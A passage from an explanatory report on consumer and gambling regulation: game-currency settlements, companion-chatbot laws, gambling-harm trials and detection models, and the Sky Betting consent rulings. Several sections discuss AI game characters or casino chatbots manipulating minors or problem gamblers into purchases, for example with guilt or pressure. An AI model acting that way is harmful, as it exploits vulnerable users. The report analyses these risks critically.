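The other settlement provided $245 million for refunds. The FTC alleged that *Fortnite*'s confusing buttons led players to buy things with a single press, that children could buy without a parent's consent, and that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The order bans charges that rely on dark patterns or lack the customer's affirmative consent, and it bars Epic from locking people out for disputing a charge. According to Venable (2022), cancelling a charge must also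 be as simple as making it.

HoYoverse, the maker of *Genshin Impact*, agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million in a settlement with the FTC. The settlement bars the company from selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. HoYoverse must also let players buy loot boxes directly with real money if it offers them for virtual currency, and it may not misrepresent their odds or prices (XboxEra, *Developer Cognosphere Banned from Selling Loot Boxes to Teens Under 16*, 2025). The company must delete data it collected from children under 13 unless it gets parental consent, according to the ESRB, the American games rating board.

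In its industry-wide *Key principles on in game virtual currencies* (2025), the CPC Network of European consumer authorities said that consumer law covers purchases with in-game currency that players have paid for, just as it covers purchases with ordinary money. Under the principles, games should show prices in real money, avoid hiding costs behind several currencies, and not force people to buy more currency than they need, according to Arthur Cox (2025).

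The seven principles are not binding, but ZwillGen's *CPCN Announces Virtual Currency Consumer Protection Guidelines* (2025) treats them as a sign of future enforcement. The European Commission (2025) describes them as minimum requirements under existing law. Industry groups dispute that reading and, as Reed Smith explains, object to the authorities' view that game currency is a "digital representation of value" and not simply digital content. If the groups are right, much of the legal basis for treating coins like money weakens.

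### When a friendly character suggests a purchase

Imagine a 14-year-old playing with an AI teammate that says, "Great shot! The frost cape would look brilliant on you, and it leaves the shop tonight." The player opens the shop, sees the price and confirms the purchase.

The Epic order would probably not prevent this sale, because the player agreed to the charge. It might if the game had treated a muttered "yeah, sure" as consent, which would resemble the old one-button purchases. The HoYoverse settlement restricts loot boxes, and the cape isn't a randomized item. Each settlement also binds only the company that signed it. General US deception law would cover a false claim that the cape was about to leave the shop, but not an honest compliment.

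The European principles would require a price in euros, but they wouldn't stop the teammate from praising the cape. The authorities' case against the game *Star Stable Online* may be more relevant. According to Insider Gaming's *European Commission Targets Exploitive Virtual In-Game Currency Practices*, the authorities objected to advertisements that appealed directly to children and to techniques that pressured players. A court would have to decide whether "would look brilliant on you" is a direct appeal to buy. The planned EU fairness law could clarify this.

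New American laws on companion chatbots come closest to covering this. Irvin and colleagues count twelve states that had passed one by July 2026. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to prevent chatbots from using manipulative tactics to deepen minors' emotional attachment, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026). The House version of the bill, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), gives examples of these tactics, including simulated guilt or loneliness when a minor tries to leave and purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Connecticut has similar rules. Such rules would cover "Buy the cape or I'll leave your squad", but probably not the compliment.

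Both states also exempt video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A shopkeeper character that talks only about swords and their prices could therefore be exempt, however hard it pushes players to buy, but a character that comforts a player about exams could not. New York and Nebraska have no such exemption for games.

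### The industry's case

The Entertainment Software Association, which represents large American game companies, opposes broad chatbot rules. In a letter about a Maryland bill, *SB 827* (2026), it argued that AI characters are low-risk entertainment, that players already know the characters are artificial, and that hourly warnings would spoil the fiction without protecting anyone. It also argued that games are expressive works protected as free speech.

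This is a strong argument when characters sell nothing. A game is worse if its monsters keep announcing that they are software, and Irvin and colleagues point out that a story about grief could lose Connecticut's exemption because its characters discuss mental health. The argument is weaker when characters sell things because, like the readers in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a player may know that a teammate is artificial without realising that the developer has told it to promote a cape. Lawmakers could write a narrower rule that covers only characters that can offer something for real money.

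## Conversations meant to reduce gambling

Some gambling companies and researchers have used conversation to get people to gamble less. The best results so far come from human callers. Chatbots have kept people replying for weeks, but no trial has clearly shown that they reduce gambling.

### Phoning the biggest losers

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, has contacted heavy gamblers since 2015 to encourage them to think about their habits. VIP hosts call similar customers, but to keep them betting. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the Norwegian programme and examines which gamblers it affected.

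The researchers drew their sample from the 10,000 customers who had lost the most in the past year, the top 0.5%. They formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex, with similar ages and losses. In each group, they randomly assigned one person to get a phone call, one to get a letter and one to get neither.

The callers were company employees trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. They told each customer that the company was contacting those who had lost the most money, "and you are one of them". They asked the customer to guess their result for the year, then offered to give the real figure. If the customer wanted to cut down, the caller helped them set a limit or take a break. Calls lasted six minutes on average. The letter contained the same information and similar questions.

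To remove the effect of luck, Jonsson and colleagues measured expected losses:

expected loss = amount staked × the company's average margin on that game

The table shows how far these fell. The 12-week figures come from *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, a later Dutch study that summarizes the trial.

| Contact | Fall after 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
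|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

The 12-month figures cover only the 596 groups in which both the call and the letter got through. Staff reached 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to phone. People who pick up and agree to discuss their losses may be more ready to change, and nobody could screen the no-contact group in the same way. If the calls did nothing for the people staff didn't reach, the 23-point gap between a call and no contact would shrink to about 15 points, which would still be a large effect for a six-minute call.

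The call worked better than a letter with the same content, which suggests that the conversation itself helped, although some people may never have read the letter. The advantage was clearest among casino players. For people who mainly played the lottery, a letter worked about as well as the call. Staff rated 58% of the casino players as ready to change by the end of the call, compared with 26% of the lottery players.

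Customers may have moved some of their gambling elsewhere, since Norsk Tipping had only about 80% of the regulated market. The trial found lower spending but didn't measure gambling problems, so it can't show whether harm fell. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a Swedish study, notes that few studies have examined such calls and that other researchers need to replicate the Norwegian result.

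Gambling operators can afford to have staff phone the customers who lose the most. At six minutes each, 10,000 calls take 1,000 hours, a little over half a year's work for one person. Sweden's state-owned operator had two or three full-time employees make its calls, according to *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator*. But if 10,000 people are 0.5% of Norsk Tipping's customers, it has about two million, and phoning them all would take 200,000 hours. A chatbot could be most useful for people who are losing money they need but will never be among the biggest losers.

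### GAMBOT, a chatbot for people who want to stop

The most thoroughly tested chatbot for gambling problems is GAMBOT, a Japanese program that predates modern LLMs and ran on LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app. *Unguided Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Intervention for Problem Gamblers Through Messaging App* (Furukawa and colleagues, 2020) tested it on people recruited through advertisements that appeared when they searched for ways to stop gambling.

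GAMBOT sent messages at about nine every evening for 28 days. On the first day, it told participants how their gambling problem ranked nationally and asked whether they wanted to stop or cut down. Later messages covered triggers, mistaken beliefs about gambling and ways of coping with urges. Participants also recorded their cravings and bets. The bot followed fixed rules, so it could respond to participants' own messages only with simple greetings or encouragement.

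The comparison group received only questionnaires. The main outcome was the change in the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which runs from 0 to 27. Scores fell by 4.4 points among the 96 people who got GAMBOT and by 3.2 points among the 101 who didn't. The difference of 1.1 points was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from a benefit of 2.8 points to a harm of 0.5). GAMBOT also had no significant effect on how often people gambled or how much they staked.

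The GAMBOT group did score better on a second questionnaire, about symptoms in the past week. But the researchers mistakenly did not give this questionnaire at the start, so the groups may already have differed. It was also one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several. The review *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) overstates the result when it lists GAMBOT as having reduced the severity of gambling problems.

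A small benefit is still possible, because So and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect twice as large as the one they observed. Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, since the software costs little to run.

GAMBOT was much better at keeping people involved. Of the 96 people who got it, 74 used it throughout the four weeks, and participants responded on 22.6 of 27 days on average. In the trial as a whole, 6.7% of people dropped out, compared with 48% in an earlier trial of online treatment. Gift cards worth about $20 may have helped. But 51 users gave GAMBOT a low score when asked if they would recommend it, and only 18 gave it a high one. A high response rate evidently doesn't show that a chatbot is helping, and the same caution applies when a company reports how many customers use its safety tools.

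A second trial, *Guided versus unguided chatbot-delivered cognitive behavioral intervention* (2024), tested whether adding a therapist would help. All 139 participants used the chatbot, and some also got personal messages from a therapist. Over 12 weeks, symptom scores fell by 10.2 points with the messages and 11.7 without them. The difference wasn't significant, so the therapists added little, if anything. The trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped, because every participant used it. People often seek help when their gambling is at its worst, so many would have improved anyway, as the comparison group did in the first trial.

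### Trials with newer AI

There seems to be no published randomised trial of an LLM chatbot for people with gambling problems. *GamblingLess*, an October 2025 paper on a different kind of support app, counts about 14 free gambling support apps and describes GAMBOT as the only on-demand app with published evaluation data.

In an Australian trial of an AI chatbot for gamblers, registered with ANZCTR as *Assessing the Impact of a Therapist-Assisted AI Chatbot*, therapists monitor the conversations. This is a sensible precaution, but the trial doesn't assign people at random, so it will be hard to separate the chatbot's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway.

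The most closely related recent results are modest. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Electronic Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment* (Wright, Quigley and Dymond, 2026) tested an automated programme that drew on motivational interviewing. The study had 83 participants in Britain, and both the programme group and the group given a comparison treatment improved, with no significant difference between them. For smoking, *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) tested a ChatGPT-based bot with 23 smokers, mainly to see whether they would accept and use it.

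Unlike GAMBOT, an LLM could ask follow-up questions, as the Norwegian callers did, so it is reasonable to expect better results, but nobody has tested this properly. Fang and colleagues' sales chatbot trial had 44,614 shoppers, more than 200 times as many people as the first GAMBOT trial.

### Detecting harm from account data

Norsk Tipping chose whom to call based on how much they had lost. To help people earlier, a company needs other signs. Five large British operators agreed on nine markers of harm, including frequent deposits, failed deposits and gambling late at night. Each marker is scored from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more out of 27 triggers some action, and higher totals count as higher levels of risk.

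Machine learning can instead identify from past cases which behaviours matter. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) matched the accounts of 945 players at a European online casino with their answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index. They trained two models on the previous 30 days of account data for 80% of the players and tested them on the other 20%.

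They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). A model gives each player a risk score, and the company flags players who score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more problem gamblers but also flags more people by mistake. The curve plots this trade-off for every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen problem gambler has a higher score than a randomly chosen player without a problem. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The better model reached 0.73, and the other reached 0.67.

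The two groups of players behaved differently, but not always in the way one might expect:

| In the previous 30 days | Problem gamblers | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| Total deposits | €432 | €631 |
| Deposits per session | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| Average result per day of gambling | €68 lost | €4 won |
| Sessions that ended with under €5 in the account | 78% | 65% |
| Took a break from gambling | 46% | 12% |

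Problem gamblers deposited less in total, probably because many had taken a break, but they lost more on the days they played. A company that looked only at monthly deposits would have missed the larger daily losses. By these figures, more than half of the players who had taken a break were problem gamblers, so a marketing system that tries to win back customers who have stopped playing would contact many people with a gambling problem.

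These players chose to open the casino's responsible gambling page and answer the questions, so 26% of them were problem gamblers, far more than among adults in general. The accuracy figures may therefore not hold for ordinary customers. Auer's company also sells player-tracking software, including the system that Fanatics uses. Readers can at least examine these results, whereas Ghaharian and colleagues had to leave many commercial systems out of their review because the companies didn't explain their methods well enough.

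### Detecting harm from what people type

FanDuel says its staff look for signs of distress in the app's chat, but it hasn't published an accuracy figure. In the closest published test, *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, Smith, Peters and Reiter (2024) trained a small language model to classify posts from a German gambling forum. They labelled 504 posts by hand without knowing which part of the forum each came from, then tested several versions of the model.

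Three measures describe how well a version did:

- precision = correct flags ÷ all flags
- recall = correct flags ÷ all posts that should have been flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The paper's summary reports a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.71, but these come from different versions of the model. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The version with 0.95 precision was rarely wrong when it flagged a post, but its recall was 0.59, so it missed about 40% of the posts it should have found. The version with the best F1 had a recall of 0.91 but a precision of only 0.61.

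Precision would probably be much lower in a casino's live chat. Half of the examples used to test the 0.95 version were about problem gambling. If only 5% of chat messages were, about half of the model's flags would be correct.

The model's mistakes are also a problem for customer service. Many false alarms from the version with the best F1 score were complaints about casinos that hadn't paid out winnings. These complaints contained words such as "money", "account" and "help", which customers often use with support bots. Newer LLMs should be better at telling a late payment from a financial crisis. A company could measure this by having gambling counsellors label a random sample of its chats.

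### A question, a limit or a ban?

A bot has to choose a response even though, as in the DraftKings example, most warnings may be wrong. Suppose 5% of 100,000 customers are being harmed, and the detector catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else:

- harmed customers flagged: 5,000 × 0.70 = 3,500
- other customers flagged: 95,000 × 0.20 = 19,000
- share of flagged customers who are harmed: 3,500 ÷ 22,500 ≈ 16%

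A model with an AUC of 0.73 would probably do worse. To identify 70% of harmed customers, it would typically have to flag more than a third of unharmed customers too, and only about 9% of the customers it flagged would be harmed ones.

A bot that banned all 22,500 people would shut out 19,000 who are not being harmed, and some of them might move to unlicensed sites. Asking a question takes those people a few seconds and gives the company new information. Suppose the bot asks whether the customer has lost more than they planned to, and 60% of the harmed customers give a worrying answer, compared with 10% of the others. The worrying answers would come from 2,100 harmed customers and 1,900 others, so just over half of this smaller group would be harmed customers.

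| Response | Harmed customers affected | Others affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ban everyone flagged | 3,500 | 19,000 |
| Ask everyone flagged a question | 3,500 | 19,000 |
| Limit deposits after a worrying answer | 2,100 | 1,900 |

A temporary deposit limit is much easier to justify for the group of 4,000 than for all 22,500, especially if customers can ask a person to review it. A ban makes more sense when someone says they can't stop or keeps trying to get around a limit.

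The plan's weakness is that people may lie, especially to a company such as FanDuel that bans anyone who admits to a gambling problem. The company therefore shouldn't dismiss other signs of harm because a customer gives a reassuring answer. The detector would also miss 1,500 of the 5,000 harmed customers, so the company would still need limits and self-exclusion tools that anyone can use. In Britain, the law also requires operators to intervene when they see signs of harm.

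### FanDuel's deposit prompts

FanDuel's Real-Time Check-In, launched in 2025, already responds in graduated steps, though it is triggered by a deposit rather than a conversation. It asks customers to reconsider unusually large deposits and, in more extreme cases, requires them to lower the amount or set a limit.

Suppose a customer usually deposits $50 and tries to deposit $400 after a bad night. The prompt arrives before they can lose the money, which is better timing than a monthly statement. Someone who has to lower a deposit also can't click past the prompt, as the ProPublica reporter did with a DraftKings warning. But the system compares customers with their own past behaviour, so someone who deposits $400 every day may never see a prompt, even if they can't afford it.

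FanDuel doesn't appear to have published any results. In its August 2026 letter to Congress, it said that 3.5 million customers had used its spending dashboard during the 2024–25 NFL season and that its parent company had spent $158 million on responsible gaming in a year. Neither figure measures the prompts' effect on deposits. FanDuel could compare customers whose deposits were just large enough to trigger a prompt with those whose deposits were just too small, much as Choi and colleagues compared debts on either side of 300 yuan. It should count deposits over the next month, because a customer who lowers one deposit can make another an hour later.

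### Posing as a customer who needs help

In *Analyzing Consumer Protection for Gamblers Across Different Online Gambling Operators*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) posed as a problem gambler and contacted customer services at 50 leading online operators. They concluded that operators' protective practices had generally improved over about three years. They did the study before LLM chatbots were common.

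Morelli, Gunnigle and colleagues report in *Accessing Responsible Gambling Information from Casinos* that people who phoned US casinos could not rely on getting information about responsible gambling. In person, casino employees provided information and leaflets but were inconsistent about online help. This evidence is thin because the phone study involved only 12 calls and the two studies together covered seven casinos (The Gambling Clinic, 2026).

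No published study seems to have tested how an LLM chatbot in a casino's live chat responds to a customer who shows signs of a gambling problem. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. An LLM could play the customer, as in De Freitas and colleagues' test of companion apps, and tell the casino's chatbot that it had lost the rent money. Researchers could repeat the conversation many times and count how often the chatbot offered help, a limit or a bonus.

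### When one company sells and protects

Helping heavy gamblers cut down can cost a company a lot of money. In Forrest and McHale's British data, the top 1% of accounts produced 37.4% of revenue. If a company phoned these customers and matched the Norwegian results, reaching 63% of them and reducing the expected losses of those reached by about a quarter compared with no contact, it would lose roughly 6% of its revenue (0.374 × 0.63 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06). A manager with a revenue target therefore has a reason not to make the calls, or to make them less effective.

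FanDuel answers that protecting customers is "core to the sustainability and success of our business over the long run", and that it wants them to enjoy its products for years. This can be true for some customers. If someone who would have quit in debt after two years instead loses a quarter less each month and stays for two years and eight months, the company earns about the same. But the argument doesn't hold for a customer who would have kept losing at the higher rate for just as long, or for a company that can cheaply replace customers who run out of money.

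The DraftKings case suggests that the same data can be used to reduce gambling or to encourage it. Samsel, Noaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling*, see promise in AI that personalises help for gamblers, but warn that personalisation by operators can deepen harm. Marionneau, Ruohio and Karlsson (2023), in *Gambling harm prevention and harm reduction in online environments*, argue that regulators and independent researchers need to help develop detection systems, because companies could otherwise use the systems to manipulate players against their own interests.

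A company could reduce the conflict by having a separate team control the risk score and letting the sales team use it only to withhold offers. Outsiders would still need evidence that this worked. The Norwegian trial offers a model, because Norsk Tipping supplied complete records of its customers' play but had no say in the study's design or what the researchers published. Regulators could make similar access for researchers a condition of a licence.

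## The Sky Betting judgment: profiling and marketing to a problem gambler

Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), a British online operator, had rules for cutting off marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but they never applied to a man known in court as RTM, who was gambling away his wages while SBG's models rated him a "high-value" customer. RTM sued under data protection law and won in the High Court in January 2025. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in April 2026, and the Supreme Court has since agreed to hear part of a further appeal. The case concerns emails and statistical profiling rather than dialogue, but marketing through chat also raises the question of what counts as a gambler's consent.

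### What SBG recorded and sent

RTM's claim covers 2017 to about the start of 2019. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that he lost £46,000. In 2017 and 2018 SBG sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails with free bets and prizes, and he often deposited money as a direct result. When he stopped using the site, the company wanted to "win back" his custom. He later asked for the data SBG held on him. That data and documents from the lawsuit filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets.

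SBG kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them continuously, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Its marketing team used models to predict customers' behaviour and fed their responses to each campaign back into the models. SBG's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. Critics of DraftKings' bonus model have made a similar argument. SBG stopped marketing to people who crossed certain financial thresholds, but these were fixed in pounds, so wealthy gamblers would reach them first. The judge found the thresholds so high that a man of RTM's modest means could not realistically reach them, even by spending everything he had.

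The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) describes how SBG said it got RTM's consent. In April 2017 he clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to track them. He received no direct marketing until 28 July, two days after he changed his preferences, according to SBG's records. In spring 2018, SBG made customers scroll through new terms and a privacy notice and tick boxes to accept them. Customers who already received marketing could opt out or "continue with my current preferences". The records show that he ticked the boxes and chose to continue. He didn't remember any of this, and said that if he had ticked anything it was to make the material go away.

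### How a click could fall short of consent

Two sets of rules applied. The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) require consent for cookies and for unsolicited marketing emails. Data protection law, which since May 2018 has mainly meant the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. One basis is consent, and another is the company's "legitimate interests", which SBG also relied on for profiling. Both sets of rules define consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, and the company has to prove that consent was given.

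The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, first considered what RTM had understood and wanted. She accepted that he had clicked on the cookie banner without thinking about it and had little idea that SBG was using his behaviour to design its marketing. That alone didn't make his consent invalid, because people are free to ignore a privacy notice. She therefore asked whether he had freely chosen to go ahead without understanding, and whether SBG could prove that he had.

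Suppose two customers click "accept" without reading. One is busy and doesn't care what happens to her data. On the judge's approach, her consent counts because she chose not to find out what she was agreeing to. The other is desperate to place a bet and clicks whatever he must to get there. His click looks the same in the company's records, but it came from a compulsion. The judge concluded that RTM was like the second customer.

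The judge thought the 2018 process was good enough to show that most customers who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But a company that relies on consent must be able to prove it for the person who challenges it, and she did not think probabilities about customers in general could outweigh specific evidence about RTM. She held that the marketing and the use of cookies for it were unlawful. The profiling was unlawful too, because in his case its only purpose was to produce the marketing.

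She described the decision as possibly "a fine balance". According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), she also limited it to the circumstances of the case and noted that the industry had since changed its practices.

### The objection that operators can't read minds

Under this test, a company with excellent forms could still break the law because of something it had no way of knowing. *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the ruling left businesses with an "ineradicable" risk of claims that they might not reasonably have been able to defend.

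Collins Rice's partial answer was that SBG didn't need to send marketing to let people gamble, and chose to send it for commercial reasons. On this view, a company that promotes a product that is dangerous to some of its buyers must accept the risk of an occasional claim.

The Court of Appeal sided with the objectors. Lord Justice Warby, with whom the other two judges agreed, pointed out that consent has to mean the same thing in every industry. Under the High Court's test, a shop would therefore also lack valid consent if a blackmailer had made its customer click "accept". Warby thought lawmakers were unlikely to have intended a rule that no company could be sure of obeying.

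He also relied on the law's wording, in which consent is "given" by an "indication" that "signifies agreement". All of these terms describe outward acts. Earlier European cases fit this reading. In one, the court rejected a lottery site's pre-ticked box because leaving a tick in place is not an action. In another, a Romanian telecoms company required customers to fill in an extra form if they refused to let it store their identity documents. Both decisions depended on what the company told people and let them do, not on what any individual was thinking.

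A company must therefore prove that the customer did something that communicated agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous when judged from the outside. For consent, it doesn't matter whether a gambling problem impaired the customer's judgement or whether the company knew about the problem. SBG and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had both accepted that such knowledge could count, but Warby disagreed, partly because a company might then have to prove that a customer was not impaired.

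The objection to the High Court's test is a good one, but it doesn't fully excuse SBG. The company couldn't know what RTM was thinking when he clicked, but it had detailed records of how he gambled. Auer and Griffiths' models suggest that such records contain some information about problem gambling, though not enough to diagnose one person. A rule based on what a company should have noticed would be fairer to both sides than one based on a customer's hidden thoughts.

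Warby suggested that other parts of the law might support a rule of that kind. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, a later click might not be "unambiguous". Warby said it might also be unfair, and so unlawful, to use someone's data when the company knew or should have known that something had overborne his will. These remarks were not needed for the decision, so they don't bind other courts. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) warns that they may still allow a new line of argument against companies.

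| Issue | High Court, January 2025 | Court of Appeal, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for consent | Includes the person's state of mind and autonomy | Depends only on what the parties did and communicated |
| Marketing emails | Unlawful, because his gambling problem undermined his consent | He had probably ticked an opt-in box; whether that tick was valid consent is undecided |
| Cookies | Use for personalised direct marketing was unlawful | No evidence that cookie data shaped the marketing he complained about |
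| Profiling | Unlawful along with the marketing | Not necessarily unlawful |

The cookie ruling shows that cookies played a smaller part in SBG's profiling than is commonly reported. SBG's evidence was that it built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and used cookies to personalise advertisements on other websites, which RTM had not complained about. On that evidence, a ban on tracking cookies would have left most of the profiling in place. SBG accepted that how it obtained consent to cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate.

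The appeal judges also found the trial unfair to SBG. RTM had argued that he opted out of marketing and never opted back in. The trial judge herself devised the theory that his addiction invalidated his consent, and SBG had little chance to answer it.

### The law as it stands

*Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* (Lopez, 2026) calls the ruling the first appellate authority on what consent means in UK data protection law. Lopez is a partner at Wiggin, the firm that represented SBG. A 2019 Court of Appeal decision had also described consent as objective, but the court apparently heard no argument on the point.

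The objective test is the current law in England and Wales, but the Supreme Court may change it. On 28 September 2026 the court gave RTM permission to appeal "in part" (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, UK Supreme Court, 2026). The case page lists three issues, including whether consent has a subjective element, but does not show which the court will hear.

Whatever happens there, no court has cleared SBG. The courts have yet to decide RTM's claims that the company used his data unfairly and for purposes it hadn't made clear. They also haven't decided how much of his loss the marketing caused, which would be as hard to establish as in the VIP lawsuits.

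### Rules from the gambling regulator

Gamblers' lawyers turn to data protection law partly because other legal claims are difficult. Cooley's *Gaming Industry Does Not Owe General Duty of Care to Customers* describes the case of Lee Gibson, who lost about £1.5 million on Betfair's betting exchange, much of it while the company's VIP team managed his account. The High Court held that operators owe customers no general duty of care to prevent gambling harm, and that the conditions of an operator's licence don't become terms of its contract with the customer.

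It is therefore mainly up to the Gambling Commission to enforce those conditions. In 2023 it fined Paddy Power £490,000 for sending a promotional notification to people who had excluded themselves, The Guardian reports. The commission has tightened three sets of marketing rules since RTM's time:

- Since February 2023, online operators have had to stop marketing and new bonuses for customers who show strong indicators of harm.
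- Since 1 May 2025, customers have had to opt in to direct marketing separately for each type of product, such as betting or casino games, and each channel, such as email or text.
- Since 19 January 2026, operators may not require customers to stake a bonus more than ten times before they can withdraw winnings from it, and may not offer promotions that combine different types of gambling.

The limit on bonus conditions can greatly reduce what a bonus costs the customer. A customer who had to stake a £20 casino bonus 50 times would bet £1,000. At Forrest and McHale's 4.2% margin for such games, that would cost £42 on average, more than twice the value of the bonus. Under the new limit, the customer has to stake at most £200, which costs £8.40 on average.

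The rule on indicators of harm is the most relevant to RTM's problem, but each operator defines the strong indicators in its own procedures. An operator could set its thresholds too high for someone on a low wage, and it would be up to the commission to notice. The opt-in rule would have required RTM to tick more boxes, but if he had ticked them, he would still have received the emails.

A customer may be able to use these rules indirectly in court. The Gambling Act requires judges to take the commission's codes into account where relevant. Warby said a court could consider a breach of a code meant to protect vulnerable people when deciding whether a company had used data fairly. If courts adopt that suggestion, an operator that sends bonuses despite strong indicators of harm could face a compensation claim as well as a fine.

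### When a support chat turns into marketing

No British court or regulator appears to have ruled on a gambling chatbot's sales talk, so any answer about how the law treats it is an inference from rules written mostly with emails and web forms in mind.

British law defines direct marketing as advertising or marketing material directed at particular individuals by any means. If a customer asks a chatbot why a withdrawal is late, the reply that it will take two days is customer service. If the chatbot adds that a free bet is waiting, that addition is very probably direct marketing, even though the customer started the conversation.

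It is less certain that PECR would require consent for that addition. Its consent rule covers unsolicited messages sent by electronic mail. An offer in response to a question about withdrawals is unsolicited, but an operator could argue that a reply in a live chat window is not electronic mail. That argument would be much weaker for a text message the next morning reminding the customer about the free bet. If the customer had asked which bonuses were available, the reply would be solicited. GDPR would apply in every case, because the operator uses personal data to decide what to offer.

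### Saying yes to a chatbot

A customer could validly consent to marketing by typing "yes" in a chat, because the GDPR's introductory text accepts written and oral statements. The question would have to be specific, such as "May we email you casino offers?" A "yes" to "Shall I keep you posted?" would probably not be enough, and a customer who carries on chatting without answering has not consented. The request should also be separate from other business. If a chatbot asks for consent while a withdrawal is on hold, the customer may reasonably think that refusing will delay the money.

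The Court of Appeal's test could be more demanding for chatbots than for web forms. Under the test, a court examines the communications between the company and the customer, which in RTM's case were standard notices and boxes. In a chat, those communications include every argument the software used to get a "yes". If the software asked again after two refusals, or hinted that the customer would lose their favourite host, the transcript would be evidence that the consent wasn't freely given.

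A polite and truthful request would probably pass the objective test, even if the operator had tested a hundred versions of the wording and picked the one that got the most people to agree. Under the High Court's test, a customer could have argued that the request exploited a compulsion, whereas under the objective test the customer would need to point to something in the exchange itself.

### Using what customers disclose

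Suppose a customer types, "I can't stop, and I've spent the rent." The operator can no longer claim that it had no way of knowing about the problem. Warby's remarks suggest that a later "yes" to offers might not count as consent, and that using the customer's data for marketing might be unfair. The operator probably couldn't rely on its legitimate interests either. SBG's barrister accepted that a gambling company can't use that basis to market to a problem gambler if it has grounds to know about the problem. The message should also count as a strong indicator of harm under the Gambling Commission's rules.

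Such a message may also be health data, which companies can use only under stricter conditions, such as explicit consent. RTM argued that his gambling records revealed an addiction and were therefore health data, but the courts have not yet decided the point. A customer who had described the addiction in words could make the argument more easily.

Customers have less protection when they disclose something that doesn't sound like a problem. Someone might explain a failed deposit by saying they get paid on Friday. A bonus sent on Friday evening would exploit that information, though nothing the customer said suggests harm. The main legal obstacle to sending it would be the GDPR's rule against reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The operator could reply that its privacy notice mentions personalised offers, and a court would have to decide whether a customer asking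 for technical help could have expected this use. The operator could avoid the dispute by keeping support transcripts out of its marketing system, which an inspector could check without reading any conversations.

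## Affordability checks in gambling and lending

Since August 2024, the Gambling Commission has required online operators to check customers' finances at much lower levels of spending than the thresholds SBG applied to RTM. In July 2026 it decided to add a deeper assessment, which operators had not begun to use by late November. People often call both "affordability checks", but Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments pilot*, an update from the commission, rejects the term for the deeper assessment because it would not estimate a customer's income or how much they could afford to gamble. Both checks look for signs that a customer already has debt problems.

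### A search of public records

The lighter check is the financial vulnerability check. The Gambling Commission's *Financial vulnerability check* rule requires an operator to run one when a customer's deposits minus withdrawals pass a threshold within any 30 days. The threshold was £500 from 30 August 2024 and has been £150 since 28 February 2025.

The operator searches public records for bankruptcies, county court judgments (court orders to pay a debt) and formal debt arrangements. It must consider the result alongside everything else it knows about the customer, respond in proportion to the risk and record its reasons. The search does not reveal missed payments that never reached a court. RTM would almost certainly have exceeded the £150 threshold, but the check would have found nothing unless he had debts on the public record.

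Webster and Sutcliffe (2026), in *Financial vulnerability checks*, report how checks at the £500 threshold worked, using data from operators that serve about 90% of British customers. Operators checked 7% of active accounts on average in the first three months, and 78% of the results arrived within ten minutes. Most operators found the information useful, and very few mentioned problems such as complaints. These are operators' own accounts, and they don't show how many checks found a problem or whether anyone gambled less afterwards. The commission has not yet published results for the £150 threshold.

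Under the rule, an operator doesn't have to recheck a customer it has checked in the past 12 months (Webster and Sutcliffe say six months). A customer who passes in January and gets a court judgment in March could therefore go unchecked until the next January, however much they deposit.

### £600 in, £470 out

Net deposits can stay low while a customer gambles a lot. This invented customer deposits £600 in a month and withdraws £470:

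| Transaction | Deposit | Withdrawal | Net deposits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | | £120 |
| 2 | | £110 | £10 |
| 3 | £130 | | £140 |
| 4 | | £120 | £20 |
| 5 | £120 | | £140 |
| 6 | | £130 | £10 |
| 7 | £130 | | £140 |
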